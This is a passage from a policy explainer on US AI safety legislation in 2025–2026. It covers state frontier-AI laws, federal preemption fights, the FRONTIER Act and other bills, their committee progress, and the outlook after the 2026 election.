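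| New York, RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reports, with a new state oversight office | Most of the developers' duties, which would leave the office little to oversee |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028 | The audits |

The large developers find these state laws acceptable. OpenAI supports all three, and both OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum. Kern expects less industry resistance to a federal bill modeled on laws the companies have already influenced. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that passed were more modest and mirrored what companies already did. A federal override of state law would therefore matter most if a state later passed a much stricter law.

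OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that together form a national baseline Congress can later adopt. This gives companies much of the uniformity they want without preemption, as long as the states keep agreeing. Lehane wrote in September that harmonizing the laws doesn't mean freezing them. But OpenAI had previously shared the administration's opposition to separate state rules, NDTV reports, and it had lobbied against some of the four California bills it endorsed that day.

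### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster and the economy grew, Broadband Breakfast reports.

Nearly 94 percent of the benefit therefore depends on how much state laws slow the adoption of AI and how much AI raises productivity. CCIA supplied its own assumptions about both, and the figure has no independent estimate behind it. If preemption speeds up adoption only half as much as CCIA assumes, and tax revenue falls in proportion, the total drops to

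$39 billion + ($561 billion ÷ 2) ≈ $320 billion.

If state laws barely affect adoption, the total is close to $39 billion. A company deciding whether to buy an AI system probably cares more about its price and usefulness than about whether the developer reports safety incidents to New York officials.

The estimate is also too broad to apply to the FRONTIER Act, because it covers state AI laws in general. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The FRONTIER Act would override far fewer state laws, so its savings would be much smaller.

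CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more concrete example at the December 1 panel, as Keith reported. Some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve this real problem, because it keeps state laws that protect minors. Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. His argument is good for laws that apply to every chatbot but weak for those that apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since few small businesses can afford to train one.

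Schruers said the industry wants a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." A federal law that set a minimum standard and let states exceed it (floor preemption) could in principle achieve this, if no state chose to go further. In the meantime, CCIA has fought state bills one at a time. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

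### From a moratorium to lawsuits

Congress has already refused to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because supporters of the moratorium such as Ted Cruz also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Governors, state attorneys general and state lawmakers had all opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A later attempt to attach preemption of state AI laws to defense legislation also failed. The 2026 bills that combine preemption with duties for developers are partly a response to these defeats.

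The White House then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws.

Within days of the order, Alan Butler argued that a president can sue a state but can't cancel its laws by executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

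Lawsuits and political pressure still had an effect. Two weeks after xAI sued Colorado, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement of the state's AI law. Three days later a court blocked enforcement, Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In May the governor signed a weaker replacement, before any court had decided whether the original law was valid. EPIC says the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

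The administration stopped a bill in Utah before it became law. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader on February 12, 2026, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

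### What does Trump object to?

The administration's March 20 legislative framework asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. Trump has also urged Congress to supersede those laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The White House therefore accepts some federal AI law but objects to burdensome rules and to states writing their own.

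Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", The Straits Times reports. His objection applies to the Sanders–Casar pause and the data center moratorium, but much less directly to the FRONTIER Act, which contains no general pause.

The Utah letter is better evidence of how the White House might respond to an audit bill, because HB 286 had similar disclosure and reporting duties and the same compute threshold. But the administration may have objected mainly to a state imposing these duties. The letter came before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials dismissed national security concerns about AI for months before that announcement, and that their statements and actions changed remarkably afterward. The May testing agreements and the June executive order came after this change,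 though both kept testing voluntary.

Critics close to the White House also argue that AI companies are lobbying for rules that protect incumbents, NDTV reports. The argument is weaker against the FRONTIER Act's audits than against a broad licensing requirement, because the audits would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. But those companies could still try to influence the detailed rules in ways that make it harder for the next competitor to grow.

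### Groups that want more protection

Labor unions and consumer advocates joined the opposition to the Great American AI Act draft in June, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing its three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

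These responses don't necessarily apply to the FRONTIER Act, which covers fewer subjects. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Someone who agreed with him might support Trahan's planned revision even if the audits stayed the same, because it would leave stricter state laws in force.

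Other groups mainly want stronger federal powers. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to stop companies from deploying catastrophically risky models. Joseph Miller, founder of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that companies probably won't take strong enough measures unless governments step in.

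EPIC criticized the White House framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". But it does want federal protections. At the December panel, Butler said Congress should find the strongest protections that states have adopted and match them in federal law. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules as they ordinarily do, without a broad preemption clause. This would work well if the federal law did match the strongest states, because a company that met the federal standard would already meet most state standards. But it wouldn't protect companies from future state laws, which is the protection they want most.

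Fiefia proposed that states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides authority in roughly this way, but the July text would also override much of his Utah bill, which he plans to reintroduce next session.

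## How far has each bill advanced?

As of December 4, 2026, no committee was known to have approved any of the current Congress's bills to test, audit, license or pause advanced AI. The proposal that advanced furthest was the Thune–Klobuchar bill, which would have had companies certify themselves. A Senate committee approved it in 2024. The first table lists the main bills that members have introduced.

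| Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Cosponsors | Last known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | November 15, 2023 | 5 at introduction | Senate Commerce approved it in July 2024; lapsed January 3, 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | Romney (R), with Reed (D), Jerry Moran (R), King (I) and Hassan (D) | December 19, 2024 | 4 | Lapsed January 3, 2025 |
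| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 29, 2025 | 2 (June 2026) | Referred to Senate Commerce on the day of introduction |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 and H.R. 9442 | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | March 25 and June 24, 2026 | 9 in the House (June 2026) | Introduced in both chambers |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 23, 2026 | 11 (November 2026) | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and House Science on the day of introduction |
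| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | At least 1 | In House Homeland Security on November 26 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | September 23, 2026 | At least 1 in the House | Introduced in both chambers |

The other proposals are drafts, frameworks and outlines.

| Proposal | Authors | Released | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
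| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Blackburn (R) | March 18, 2026 | Discussion draft, not introduced by March 26 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June 4, 2026 | Discussion draft, later split into separate bills |
| SAFE AI Act proposal | Warner (D) | July 2026 | Framework |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Not public | Still being written on October 7 |
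| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (D) | October 1, 2026 | Framework on November 28 |
| Frontier AI framework | Cantwell (D) | October 7, 2026 | Framework |
| AI safety outline | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | November 19, 2026 | Outline |

### The committee approval in 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 on July 31, 2024, after replacing its text. The bill's lead sponsor was a Republican, but Democrats controlled the Senate at the time, and Cantwell, a Democrat, chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, according to MeriTalk. The full Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed five months after the committee approved it.

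Thune became majority leader that January, which gave him control of the Senate's schedule. He could bring a finished bill to the floor, but he couldn't settle what it should require. Twenty-one months later, he was working on the new draft with Cruz and Klobuchar and still had no AI safety bill ready for a vote.

### Why S. 2938 stayed in committee

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the same committee. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on it, so they needed help from a member. Blackburn, who chairs one of its subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that the bill might now have enough influence behind it to be considered, although opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. As of June, she was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored the bill, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

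Cruz, the committee's chair, was negotiating another proposal with Thune and Klobuchar, while Cantwell, the senior Democrat, was preparing her own framework. A chair who is writing a bill has little reason to spend committee time on a competing one. This probably hurt S. 2938 at least as much as any objection to its testing program.

### Eleven bills from one draft

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft Great American AI Act into 11 bills and sent each to the House committee responsible for its subject, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, any of which could have held it up.

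The House Science Committee, which oversees federal research and technology programs, approved its share of the eleven bills in July, though how many it approved is unclear. Saxena first reports that the committee cleared all eleven, but later writes that the bills went to different committees and that House Science cleared those assigned to it. The second account is more plausible because the draft also covered teacher training and workforce programs, which other committees normally handle. None of the bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

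The FRONTIER Act wasn't among the bills approved in July, mainly because another committee has the lead on it. LegiScan lists the House Energy and Commerce Committee first, with House Science considering only the provisions within its jurisdiction. The bill also came late, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with about a week of July left (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

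Splitting the draft made it easier for the less disputed parts to advance, but it left the safety rules in a separate bill without popular items, such as research funding, to attract votes. Obernolte wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and he hoped to recombine the pieces into a single bill that the House could vote on in December.

The hearing probably didn't take place in November. Broadband Breakfast described the bill's history and planned revision in detail on November 29 without mentioning a hearing, though it could have left one out.

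The number of cosponsors has grown slowly. LegiScan listed five in early September, three Democrats and two Republicans. By November 18 there were 11, out of the House's 435 members, according to Crowell & Moring. One supporter, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he had backed the original draft so that the sponsors could develop a better bill.

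### The push for a vote in September 2026

Interest rose sharply in September after several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Within a week, members of both parties had started new efforts and revived old ones, Solender reported on September 15.

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that the summer's incidents had left no doubt that AI agents could damage the country's computer systems. Lieu promoted his kill switch bill, while Obernolte and Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus also planned to start work on a federal framework.

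On September 16, Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, to cancel a planned recess and vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo thought Congress could move quickly on disclosure and outside audits, which both large developers and safety advocates already supported. Saxena quoted him as saying, "We need to get Jay's [Obernolte's] legislation done."

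Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before the six-week recess, which ended after the election. He told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day Trump dismissed warnings about AI destroying humanity as a hoax. The Senate also left without advancing a comprehensive AI package, MeriTalk reported.

The House passed a data center bill on the day of the Democrats' letter. The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would have state regulators consider making data centers that use more than 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. It passed 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats later blocked it on a 57-to-43 vote, three votes short of the number needed to end debate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The House had time to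 vote on AI-related legislation that week, so the recess alone doesn't explain why the safety bills didn't advance.

Solender points out that crises often revive cooperation between the parties. After the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, for example, Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But President Biden supported those laws and the leaders of both chambers brought them to a vote, whereas in September 2026 neither Trump nor Johnson wanted the House to act on AI safety.

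### After the election

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass the bill during the lame-duck session that began that month, the period after an election before new members take office.

House Republicans also hoped to pass AI legislation before losing their majority. On November 24, Obernolte said lawmakers had made significant progress on a bill from the summer, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. It isn't clear which bill he meant. The article describes a bill that would establish CAISI, the government's AI testing center, in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The July text of the FRONTIER Act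 contains no such funding, so Obernolte may have been referring to another part of the original package.

Republicans will lose control of the agenda after the January deadline, so a compromise now may be the best they can get. They can't pass a bill alone before then because they need Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could instead push for stronger safeguards next year. Trahan's plan to protect stricter state laws, released on November 19, made Democrats even less likely to accept the July text.

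Timing is another obstacle, because under the ten-day rule for unsigned bills, a bill would have to reach Trump by about December 22 to become law without his signature. If it reached him later, he could block it by not signing it, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

### What is in the defense bill?

The likeliest route for AI legislation in December is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the military. Congress has passed one every year for at least half a century, so members try to attach proposals that might not pass alone. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills on chips. The last approval came on December 3 from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, reported Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

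- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor the inventory, to keep them from being diverted to China.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already there.

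The ban on chip sales may have weakened during the negotiations. In November, Lau and colleagues described an updated version that would have made the ban permanent.

These measures could slow the training of frontier models in China, but they wouldn't require an American developer to test a model, hire an auditor or obey a shutdown order. Eastland mentions no such provision in the defense bill, but leaders had not released the final text by December 4, so its contents were still uncertain. Lawmakers removed a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

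Lawmakers from both parties were critical of chip sales to China, and the defense bill gave them a way to advance the chip bills by a deadline. Supporters of the safety bills could point to a crisis in September, but leaders were not willing to attach those bills to must-pass legislation.

### What changes on January 3, 2027?

Every bill in the first table that is still pending will lapse unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56-to-44 majority in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. If every member votes and Democrats stay united, they will need the following help from Republicans:

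| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A Democratic bill could therefore pass the House without any Republican support and pass the Senate with four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would be much harder. It would take about 30 Republican votes in the House, and the FRONTIER Act had only three Republican sponsors in early September, including Obernolte.

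New committee chairs will decide which bills get a markup. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to replace Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, at Energy and Commerce, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). At least 12 of the committee's current members are leaving, eight of them Republicans. In the Senate, Cantwell could return as Commerce chair, replacing Cruz. She could then turn her framework into a bill and schedule a markup for it, or schedule one for a new version of S. 2938.

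Lieu will have more influence too. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest leadership post, on November 18, so he will help set the House's agenda from January. His bill stayed in committee there this year.

Leaders also have to decide whether AI needs its own committee. Lieu privately proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat expected to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not taken a public position.

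A select committee could spare sponsors from dividing a broad AI bill among eight committees, as Obernolte and Trahan did. But many select committees can only investigate and recommend. Unless this one could send bills to the floor, it would add another round of hearings before the same committees took up the legislation.

The election also gave AI bills some new supporters. Abdul El-Sayed will enter the Senate with his proposal to ban superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, will join the House, as will William Lawrence of Michigan, who called for a pause in AI development. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll is weak evidence of a mandate for any of the safety bills, because the question didn't separate voters worried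 about catastrophic risk from those worried about electricity bills or a data center near their home.

### Who plans to try again?

Trahan and Lieu have the clearest plans for 2027, though Trahan's plan is for her rewritten version of the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring reports that Lieu plans to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Like Trahan, he wants federal rules to leave stricter state laws in place. The two Democrats' audit bills could therefore compete for the same committee's time unless the sponsors combine them.

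Khanna, who cosponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, also plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of federal safeguards is in place. Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy could turn their outline into a bill too. Maloy is a Republican, so their effort would have support from both parties from the start, while Trahan may lose her Republican partner.

Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders all have Senate terms that run well past January, so they could refile their bills unchanged. That would be the simplest course for Hawley and Blumenthal, who asked for a vote only in September. But Hawley will be in the minority, so Blumenthal may have to lead the effort to get their bill through a Democratic committee.

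The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may help members of both parties agree on bill text. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, is one of its three leaders. The group also plans to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess serious AI incidents as they happen, which can inform Congress's response. But a caucus can't mark up a bill or send one to the floor.

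### Has support from both parties helped?

Bipartisan sponsorship has not yet been enough to advance a frontier safety bill in this Congress. S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all have Republican and Democratic sponsors, but none is known to have advanced further than the one-party bills from Sanders and his House allies. Two other bipartisan AI bills, both from Obernolte and Lieu, had not received a markup by November 26: the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which packages more than 20 earlier proposals, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), which went to committee in May 2025.

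Still, the AI bills that have advanced all drew support from both parties. The Thune–Klobuchar bill and the House Science bills won committee approval, but they placed lighter duties or none on frontier developers. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting bill that also covers data centers' electricity costs, advanced furthest. Trump signed it on December 3, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). That was within three months of its introduction, although House Republicans had worked on permitting reform throughout the Congress.

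The permitting law gave Republicans the faster permits they wanted in exchange for limits on what data centers add to household bills. The July text of the FRONTIER Act offered a similar trade, with audits and incident reports in return for overriding some state laws. Trahan's revision would give Republicans and the industry much less of what they wanted, but she will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.
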